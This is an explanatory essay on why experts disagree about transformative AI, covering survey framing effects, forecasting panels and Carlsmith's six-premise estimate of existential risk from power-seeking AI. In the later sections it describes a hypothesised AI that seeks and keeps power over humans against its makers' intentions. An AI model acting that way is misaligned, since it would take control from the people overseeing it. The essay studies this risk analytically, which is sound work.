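# Snap judgment and modular causal analysis as explanations for expert disagreement about transformative AI

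## What separates a snap judgment from a modular causal analysis?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It has never arrived before, so anyone who puts a date or a probability on it has to exercise judgment. A snap judgment is an estimate made quickly from an overall impression, without working out any intermediate steps. In a modular causal analysis, a person splits the claim into causally linked steps, estimates each step separately, and combines the estimates by a stated rule, usually multiplication. Both terms describe ways of judging, and neither belongs to a particular camp. People who follow AI closely give dates decades apart, and one proposed explanation is that some of them make snap judgments while others use modular causal analysis.

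### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel also includes superforecasters, generalists with top records on questions that mostly resolved within months or a few years. Their median forecasts were 80% and 2047.

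The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is far on the other side of this disagreement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained that people who argue about "timelines" often have different milestones in mind.

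He has a point, and it applies to the numbers above. A superhuman AI researcher replaces one kind of staff at one kind of company, so it is a poor match for the panel's AGI. Lifland and colleagues' white-collar milestone is a closer match, requiring AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The panel's AGI needs less skill. It must beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. But it must also be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour, and convince a majority of the panel, and each of these requirements can make the date later. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, an assumption that isn't part of the panel's question.

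The two groups also had somewhat different evidence. The panel answered about six months before METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues cite that estimate as the biggest reason they changed their view. Their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer.

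The gap is wider still because the panel's 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the medians gives rough unconditional probabilities of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 by 2039, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 by 2050, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 by 2065, so even odds fall between 2050 and 2065. The disagreement between about 20% by 2039 and 35–65% before 2028 is large however one adjusts for definitions.

In the same survey, the institute asked experts where AI will stand in 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society. On average, they gave a 24% chance to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level above it, for a total of 35% for something close to transformative AI as defined here. That is well above the 20% or so for AGI at about the same date. The two answers can both be right, because one is an average and the other comes from medians, and because AI might remake society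 without passing the AGI test. Other writers define transformative AI differently. In *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky means AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) mean AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and they note that the field has no agreed threshold.

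*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own stated uncertainty. A theory of why experts disagree needs to explain only the differences between experts.

### Three distinctions that people run together

The contrast between a snap judgment and a modular causal analysis combines three separate choices: whether to judge quickly or slowly, whether to rely on intuition or analysis, and whether to look to the past or use a causal model.

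The first difference is speed. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, placed their view between those of two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. After looking more closely at the two forecasters' numbers, the commenter retracted this and said they were near Lifland on both milestones, adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". In this case, more time alone changed the answer modestly.

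A person can think about a question for months and still answer it as a whole, making a considered overall judgment that is neither quick nor modular. Forecasters who build models often make such judgments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when AI will automate coding so fully that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Each forecaster chose values for the parameters of a mathematical model, used software to compute the dates, and then adjusted the output. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% probability by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered the probability by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered flaws in the model. He had done the same with a previous model's estimate for a slightly harder milestone,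 changing it from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 is the better guess.

A model from Epoch, an AI research organisation, gave 2036 as the median arrival year for transformative AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* warns that this output follows from extrapolated trends and does not represent what Epoch's staff believe, all things considered.

Someone has to judge each step of a modular analysis, and that judgment can be a snap one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo writes that he did no sums in his head and "just made guesses about the parameters", though he had evidence for those guesses, including surveys of Anthropic's employees.

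The remaining choice is whether to start from past cases or from mechanism. A forecaster who starts from past cases picks a reference class, a set of similar situations, and asks how often the outcome occurred in it (the base rate). A forecaster who starts from mechanism asks what would have to happen to produce the outcome, and how soon that could happen. Karnofsky's older essay describes a report of each kind. The first used only how long people have tried to build transformative AI, how much they have invested, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Its central estimate was a 13% chance of transformative AI by 2060. The second, the "biological anchors" report, estimated what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that humans do, and when someone could afford it. Karnofsky read it as giving about a 50% chance by 2055.

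Both numbers came from long technical reports that outside experts reviewed, so haste cannot explain the difference between them. Karnofsky weighed these and several other angles and reached a considered overall judgment of about 50% by 2060, which is much closer to the mechanism estimate. Someone else could weight the two reports differently and arrive at 25% without making an arithmetic error. A snap judgment can also draw on past cases, as when someone quickly reasons that "people have promised this for seventy years, so 5%."

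### A worked example

Suppose a person is asked how likely AI is to transform society by 2050 and immediately answers 30%, a number invented for this example. Later, the same person breaks the question into parts.

- AI systems can do most research and engineering work by 2040: 0.7.
- If so, firms can run them cheaply enough to use them throughout the economy: 0.6.
- If both of those hold, the effect on society by 2050 rivals the industrial revolution: 0.5.

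The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The person then notices a second route. If the first step fails, which has a probability of 0.3, many narrow systems might still add up to the same change. The person gives this a probability of 0.1, which adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and brings the total to 0.24.

The second and third numbers in the list are conditional probabilities, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Writing A for the first step, B for the second and T for the transformation, the person has computed

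P(T) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(T | A and B) + P(not A) × P(T | not A).

The formula leaves out the possibility that AI can do the research and firms cannot use it cheaply everywhere, but society changes anyway because a few expensive systems make important discoveries. The first two conditions hold together with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the person gives the transformation a 0.2 chance in that case, this branch adds 0.056 and the total rises to 29.6%, almost exactly the original snap judgment. We therefore can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether the drop from 30% to 24% means that the impression was too high or that the list of routes was too short.

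A modular causal analysis has to give a reason to think that one step brings about the next, which conditional forecasts alone do not provide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. These forecasts don't show that speed causes the whole difference, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between states, which could add danger of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts. Someone who asks how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election usually wants to know what their winning would cause, but the conditional question does not quite ask that.

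To judge which of the person's two answers is better, forecasters would usually check calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. If society is not transformed by 2050, the snap judgment scores 0.30² = 0.09 and the analysis 0.24² = 0.058. If it is, they score 0.49 and 0.578. A single event favors whichever answer was closer to the outcome, but gives almost no evidence about which method is better. Comparing the methods requires many resolved questions, and the long-range ones have not resolved. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by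 Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters did as well on events 300 days away as regular forecasters did at 60 days. That is impressive, but 300 days is far shorter than the time left until 2047.

### Three explanations, and what each predicts

If haste causes the disagreement, the wording or format of a question should change people's answers even when its content stays the same (a framing effect), because someone who answers from an impression has little to check the answer against. More time should also bring people closer together. Karnofsky suspected haste among AI researchers, and saw "some signs they aren't thinking too hard about the matter". Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a 2016 survey in which two supposedly equivalent questions produced medians of 45 and 120 years. It is harder to argue that the institute's panel was hasty, since Murphy and colleagues had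 1.7 million words of participants' written reasons to analyse, although people can write their reasons after they have settled on a number.

Convergence over time would also be weaker evidence for haste than it looks, because people who spend weeks on a question learn new facts and defer to each other. For example, when Kokotajlo estimated how fast AI's boost to coders is growing, the employee surveys pointed to a doubling time of about three and a half months. He chose five, partly because he respects colleagues who think the growth is slower. This narrowed the gap between his estimate and theirs, even though nobody had been hasty.

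If method causes the disagreement, one person should reach different answers with different methods, as in the worked example, and two people who switch to the same method should move closer to each other. A single person's switch is easy to observe but hard to interpret. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of dating automated coding gave him basically the same answer, but all three were modular, so the comparison didn't test snap judgment. The authors also admit that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their parameters, although they tried not to look at the results first. An overall impression can influence the step estimates in this way, and the two methods then agree because they weren't independent. A clean test would have to collect the step estimates before the person knows what total they produce.

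The third possibility is that experts hold different beliefs about the world. In that case, the disagreement should persist after long analysis, including long argument between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who doubt it, and it should be traceable to particular steps. A second invented person might accept every number in the worked example except the one for the last of the three steps, which they put at 0.1 instead of 0.5. Their total would be 0.042 + 0.03, or about 7%. The two people would then be 17 percentage points apart, entirely because they disagree about whether cheap and capable AI would remake society by 2050. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change a person's view of the larger claim.

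Real disputes are sometimes about a single link in a causal argument. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam accepts that AI systems are impressive but questions an assumption behind many forecasts of early transformative AI. These forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Naam argues that success on such benchmark tasks does not carry over to the messier work inside AI companies, and he cites data from OpenAI and Google in which the tasks that AI can manage are much shorter. More measurement could settle that disagreement, but it might not change the AI Futures Project's forecasts much. By August, the project already gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, reasoning that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to automated coding.

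Researchers can also look for cruxes on purpose. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, conditional on several hypothetical developments. Everyone had to assume the same development before answering, so any remaining disagreement could not come from different expectations about whether that development would happen.

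## Do AI researchers answer surveys from a causal model or on the spot?

If AI researchers answer surveys with snap judgments, their answers should show large framing effects. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked thousands of AI researchers differently worded questions, and some changes in wording moved their answers by decades.

### The surveys and their results

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 round, for which the team tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. They wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The 2022 round got 738 responses from people who had published at two of those venues, a rate of 17%. To avoid attracting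 mainly people with strong views, the team described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. People who worked in industry were still underrepresented, at 61% as common among those who responded as among those who didn't.

To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The team told both groups to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

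In 2023, the 1,714 people with usable answers to the task question collectively gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 people who answered the occupation question gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A similar gap appears in every round.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
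| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The response rate was 10%, and the analysis included 1,580 people. Measured in years, the gap is the smallest so far, but both dates have also come closer. In 2016, the occupation date was 2.7 times as far from the time of the survey as the task date, and in 2024 it was about 4.1 times as far. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey still don't know why the gap is so large.

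The team also randomised how the questions asked for forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the task question. In 2023, forecasts of machines doing every task reached a 50% chance at 17 years among people who gave years, and at 34 years among people who gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022.

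### What a coherent model would require

Grace's team randomly asked some respondents for the number of years until there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task, and others for the probability of this within 10, 20 and 40 years. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held about the same beliefs on average. Both formats also ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so the choice of format shouldn't matter. But the curve reaches 50% at 17 years when people answer in years, and at 34 years when they answer in probabilities.

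The comparison between tasks and occupations is stranger. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. If G(t) is the probability that machines can do every occupation within t years, coherence requires G(t) ≥ F(t) for every t. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date, but the researchers put it 69 years later.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander takes the 2016 gap as a sign that respondents were inventing their answers. He argues that many of them had built computer vision programs or factory robots and might never have thought about human-level AI in these terms, so they would have had no complex model to consult. He compares them to the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". He thinks people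 understood that these were the same group, but formed an opinion as they answered and were influenced by the friendlier word.

### Could careful people have given these answers?

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because "task" and "occupation" are not synonyms in the way that "gay" and "homosexual" are. A researcher might think of a task as something short and well defined, like folding laundry or writing a quicksort program, and of an occupation as also involving long projects, unclear goals and responsibility for mistakes. On that reading, machines could do every task long before they could do every job. Naam reached a similar view by analysis when he complained that success on benchmark tasks doesn't carry over to messier work. Grace and colleagues accept that respondents may have seen the two milestones as less closely connected than the definitions imply. But only a very strong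 version of this view would explain a gap of almost seventy years between them, particularly since the instructions rule out slow adoption as a reason.

The task question, but not the occupation question, told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who thought a war or a collapse was likely would therefore have had a reason to give a later date for occupations, although the chance of disruption would have to be large to produce much of the gap.

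People who got the occupation question first dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, and dated that, before saying when every occupation would be automatable. These steps led them through a rough version of splitting the question into parts, while people who got the task question had no such steps before it. Some of the gap might therefore come from how people reached their answers, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may give a later date than someone picturing AI in general. The survey can't separate this from the effect of the wording, as the two always changed together. Respondents also may not have thought carefully about which jobs would be last, since the kind they named most often was their own, "computer and mathematical".

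None of this accounts for the effect of asking for years or probabilities, where the milestone was identical. The statistics are one possible explanation. Each person gave only three points, so the analysts had to fit a curve to them and then average everybody's curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. For the task question, the 17 and 34 years lie within the 40 years that respondents were asked about, so the difference doesn't depend on extending the curves into the far future. The date of 2116 is less reliable. It was 93 years away, and people who gave probabilities for occupations went no further than 50 years ahead, so the date depends partly on the shape of the fitted curve. Even so, the 10% dates for tasks and occupations were 4 and 14 years away, a gap nearly as large, proportionally,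 as the one between the 50% dates.

A change in wording can also shift the average a lot even if most respondents would give the same answer either way. Suppose six out of ten researchers have a firm view and say 30 years under any wording, while the other four guess, saying 20 years under one wording and 100 under another. The average rises from 26 years to 58. (AI Impacts averages probability curves instead of dates, but the same thing can happen.) A large framing effect therefore shows that some respondents lacked a stable answer, but not that most did.

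A better test would give the same person both wordings, but each respondent kept one format throughout and answered only one of the two questions about human-level AI. The closest thing to a check within individuals comes from the data cleaning. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered the timing questions in 2023 gave lower probabilities for longer periods, which is impossible because a milestone reached within 10 years has also been reached within 20. Some of them seem to have thought that their three probabilities had to add up to 100%. Roughly 93% of people passed this check, but it is an easy one. Grace and colleagues removed the failing answers before the analysis, so they can't explain the framing effects.

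A third estimate comes from asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until their area reached human level, close to the 24 years from the direct task question and far below the 93 years for occupations. The calculation is crude, since nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything, and 60% of respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers. Still, it suggests that the task date fits what these researchers believe about their own work, whether or not they used that reasoning to reach it.

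### How much thought went into the answers

The team estimates that the median respondent finished the survey in 16 minutes. A typical respondent gave three numbers for each of four narrow milestones and three more for human-level AI, then answered questions on risks and policy. That leaves about a minute per number at most. Respondents had no reason to prepare, since the invitation didn't tell them what the questions would be.

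Response speed alone can't show whether people formed their views on the spot, because someone who worked out a view years ago can write it down in seconds. When asked how much they had previously thought about when human-level AI would arrive, 7.6% of respondents chose the top answer, "a great deal", and 10.3% chose it when asked the same about the effects of human-level AI on society. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the examples given with the second question described "a great deal" as having a particular interest in the subject, and "a lot", the next answer down, as having thought enough to have views of one's own. Some people outside the top group will therefore have had considered opinions, and some inside it may have read about the subject for years without modelling anything.

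Grace and colleagues compare people who had thought more about the subject with those who had thought less, but only on risk and not on dates, and the results are hard to reconcile. On the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, and those who had thought little had a median of 5%. In one table on how human-level AI would turn out, both groups have a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. In another, 71% of the group that had thought more put such outcomes above 10%, which would make that group's median higher than 10%. Grace and colleagues also warn that worry can cause people to think about a subject, so even a clear difference wouldn't show that thinking had changed anyone's mind.

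Changes in the answers over time give some support to both sides. Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "hard but not impossible, so thirty years", and repeat it whenever asked. If they always did this, their predicted dates would slip by a year every year. He compared predictions for 32 narrower milestones in 2016 and 2022 and found that the median date had slipped by three years in six, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, however, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the predicted date moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations. So the researchers were responding to evidence under both wordings. That is compatible with a causal model, but also with a general impression that AI had suddenly become more impressive.

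AI Impacts calls the survey answers guesses, argues that policy has to rest on guesses of some sort, and advises readers to treat these as "rough estimates". Grace doesn't claim that the respondents used causal models.

### When the format changes the number

The largest framing effect in this area comes from the public. In a survey published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues, who cite the same research, say that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI also differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between formats.

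Nobody with even a rough model of how humanity might die out would accept both numbers. But the experiment changed both the format and the examples, and the examples may account for most of the difference. A person who has just read about lightning will look for a number that feels right by comparison. Grace and colleagues think that knowledge and quantitative training may protect AI researchers from such large swings, though their survey of researchers didn't include a "1 in X" version.

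The survey did ask about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways, all in percentages, and here the wording mattered much less. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was 47% for AI advances in general, 51% for a failure to control AI, and 41% for AI advances within the next 100 years. A failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it shouldn't be rated more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, although with samples of this size the difference could be chance.

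A 2025 dispute over the institute's expert panel shows that a number can mislead even when the experts have done nothing wrong. Murphy and colleagues gave the panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. They also objected that panelists who expected less had no option to choose. A coauthor of the report replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

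The critics also objected that the institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and had then presented the answers as probabilities. Two experts might both answer 23% for rapid progress but mean different things. One might be certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. The other might think there is a 23% chance of a revolution that leads everybody to choose it. The institute accepted the objection. According to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and the blogger titotal had a large part in getting this changed.

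### How much of the disagreement is left

Differences in question wording can account for much of the gap between headline forecasts. Someone who quotes 2047 and someone who quotes 2116 may be citing the same survey from the same month, which assigned researchers to different questions at random. A gap of a few decades between the forecasts of two surveys that asked different questions is therefore weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

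But wording can't explain why people give very different answers to the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a question on whether, by 2040, AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In the institute's 2025 panel, one quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Some of them may have been guessing, which would spread the answers out.

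The AI Impacts results also provide little evidence about people who have spent years on the question, whose disagreement is the most puzzling. Most respondents were researchers without a special interest in timing, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because those companies now publish less at the venues it was drawn from. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project who takes dates from a mathematical model is unlikely to show the inconsistency between years and probabilities, since software calculates both from the same curve. The phrasing of a question might still affect the parameters they choose or the adjustments they make by hand afterwards. Two forecasters whose answers are each internally consistent can also still disagree by decades.

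Grace's team has put the anonymised answers online, which would allow a more direct test using the 7.6% who had thought "a great deal" about timing. If they were spread evenly, about 130 of them answered the task question in 2023, roughly 65 in each format. If their dates also double when they answer in probabilities, long interest in the subject does not prevent the framing effect. If the difference shrinks or disappears, the framing effects come mostly from people who were considering the question for the first time.

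## What happens when the case for AI catastrophe is estimated step by step?

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had about a minute for each number. By contrast, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a long report devoted to one probability, that of humanity losing control of AI by 2070 with disastrous results. Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the claim into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities together. Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters then made their own estimates, nearly all of them using the same six premises. Their answers show how far people can disagree even when they share a modular causal analysis.

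### The six premises

Carlsmith considers a kind of AI he calls an APS system (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system whose goals differ from what its makers intended might try to take power from humans and keep it.

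Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
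5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had: 95%.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The first four give about 14%, which is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage by this route (about six Hurricane Katrinas, by his count). If that happened, he thought people were somewhat more likely than not to regain control.

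He gave the third premise 40%. He expected a fully safe APS system to be very hard to build, because developers choose systems for their observed behaviour and don't directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But the premise also requires that unsafe systems still look worth deploying. He expected testing to expose many of them, and fear of regulation and liability to deter companies from deploying others.

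Some of the other numbers had less analysis behind them. Carlsmith took the 65% for the first premise from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other investigations and expert opinion. He didn't discuss that forecast in the report. He also admits that he hadn't thought much about the last premise.

He also acknowledged that the result was unstable. When he put low and high estimates into all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He felt that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that the people he talked to most about AI were mostly already worried about it. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new numbers for the premises, but changing one could have been enough. Raising the fifth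 premise from 40% to 80%, for example, would double the total.

### How errors combine

Multiplying probabilities across many steps makes the result sensitive to how confident a person tends to be. Someone who gives each of six steps 90% gets 53% overall, while 80% per step gives 26% and 70% gives 12%. Few people could reliably say whether a claim about AI in 2070 deserves 70% or 80%, but choosing 80% instead of 70% at every step more than doubles the result.

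Errors in the estimates distort the product more when they all point the same way. Suppose each of six estimates is wrong by a factor of 1.3. If all six are too low, the product is too low by a factor of 1.3⁶, or about 4.8. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. The typical combined error is then a factor of 1.3^√6, or about 1.9, because the logarithms of the errors add, and the typical size of a sum of n independent errors grows with √n instead of n.

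Dividing and multiplying Carlsmith's 5.1% by 1.9 gives a range from 2.7% to about 10%. If his probabilities for all six premises were too high by a factor of 1.3, the correct total would be 1.1%. Errors in the other direction are more limited because no probability can exceed 100%. Raising each probability by a factor of 1.3, capped at 100%, gives a total of 19%.

The errors in these estimates are unlikely to be fully independent. Someone with a low opinion of governments and companies will probably give higher estimates for the third, fourth and fifth premises, and if that opinion is mistaken, all three will be too high.

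### Where the reviewers split

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates run from 0.00002%, given by the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, given by Nate Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI catastrophe for many years. The median of the twelve is between 2% and 3.5%, not far below Carlsmith's figure.

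The table compares Carlsmith's estimates with the range of the reviewers' estimates and the median from a later study of superforecasters. The ranges for the premises exclude Soares, who worked mainly with a shorter version of the argument, and an anonymous reviewer who mostly gave bounds and may have misread the last premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters' median |
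|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

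The reviewers disagreed least about the last premise, and all except Thorstad gave at least 50% to strong incentives. They disagreed much more about the other four premises. Thorstad's total is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to safe systems being much harder to build and 0.5% to humanity losing power for good. He wanted a stronger argument that APS systems would seek power at all, and doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts for the AI Futures Project, gave the same two premises 75% and 95%. He thought there were many ways the world might not get smaller failures as a warning, and he expected a poor response if it did.

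People can reach similar totals from opposite estimates of the individual premises. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance to APS systems by 2070, but a 95% chance to a trillion dollars of damage if the earlier premises hold. An anonymous reviewer gave the same two premises 90% and 10%. Both totals were about 2%, so a survey that collected only totals would have recorded the two as agreeing.

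Large differences between totals, on the other hand, don't require a large difference on any single premise. Eli Lifland, also now at the AI Futures Project, estimated 30%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner 0.5%. Lifland's total is 58 times as high, but their largest difference on any premise is a factor of 4, on whether humanity loses power. Lifland is higher by a factor of 2.6 on the timing of APS systems, and by less than 2 on each of the others. Because he is higher on all six premises, the differences multiply. If two people differ by a little over a factor of two on each of six premises, always in the same direction, their totals will differ by a factor of about a hundred.

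The reviewers read the same argument and most of them estimated the same steps, but their estimates still differed by a factor of millions. This counts against the idea that people disagree about AI because some of them use causal steps and others don't. However, nobody recorded the reviewers' estimates before they read the argument, so the shared premises may have reduced their disagreement.

The reviews also provide little evidence of how a step-by-step answer compares with an overall impression. Ten reviewers gave a number for all six premises, and eight of them gave an overall estimate that matches the product, allowing for rounding. The exceptions are Kokotajlo, whose premises multiply to 44% but who estimated 65% overall, and Soares, whose premises multiply to 69% but who estimated at least 77%. Both worried that long chains of premises produce totals that are too low. Soares also allowed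 for catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, and Kokotajlo's 65% may include some of these.

### The superforecasters' 1%

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc. to have superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, review his report and estimate the same premises. The group included both AI experts and people without that expertise. They first answered a survey individually. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could work together and challenge each other's views, and where more superforecasters joined them. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

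The superforecasters found the first half of the argument more convincing than Carlsmith did. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They thought powerful, hard-to-control AI was quite likely to come, but that people would contain it. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%.

That 0.5% is already below the 1% that the superforecasters gave for all six premises together, and all six medians multiply to only 0.2%. The figures differ because the 1% is the median of the superforecasters' overall estimates for the whole chain, not the product of the medians for each premise.

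Even if they had all multiplied correctly, the two figures could differ. Suppose three forecasters judge three steps. Each gives 10% to two of the steps and 90% to the other, but they disagree about which step deserves the 90%. The median for every step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 0.1%. Each forecaster's own product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%, so the median of those products is also 0.9%, nine times as high. The product of the medians is lower because it combines three low estimates, while every forecaster gave one step a high estimate.

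The difference can also go the other way. For the nine reviewers other than Soares who gave all six numbers, the medians multiply to 9.6%, but the median of their individual products is 3.5%. Many of these reviewers gave one or two very low numbers, but on different premises. A single low number pulls down that reviewer's product but barely changes the median for the premise. The two calculations are guaranteed to agree only in special cases, such as when the same reviewer has the median number on every premise and also the median product.

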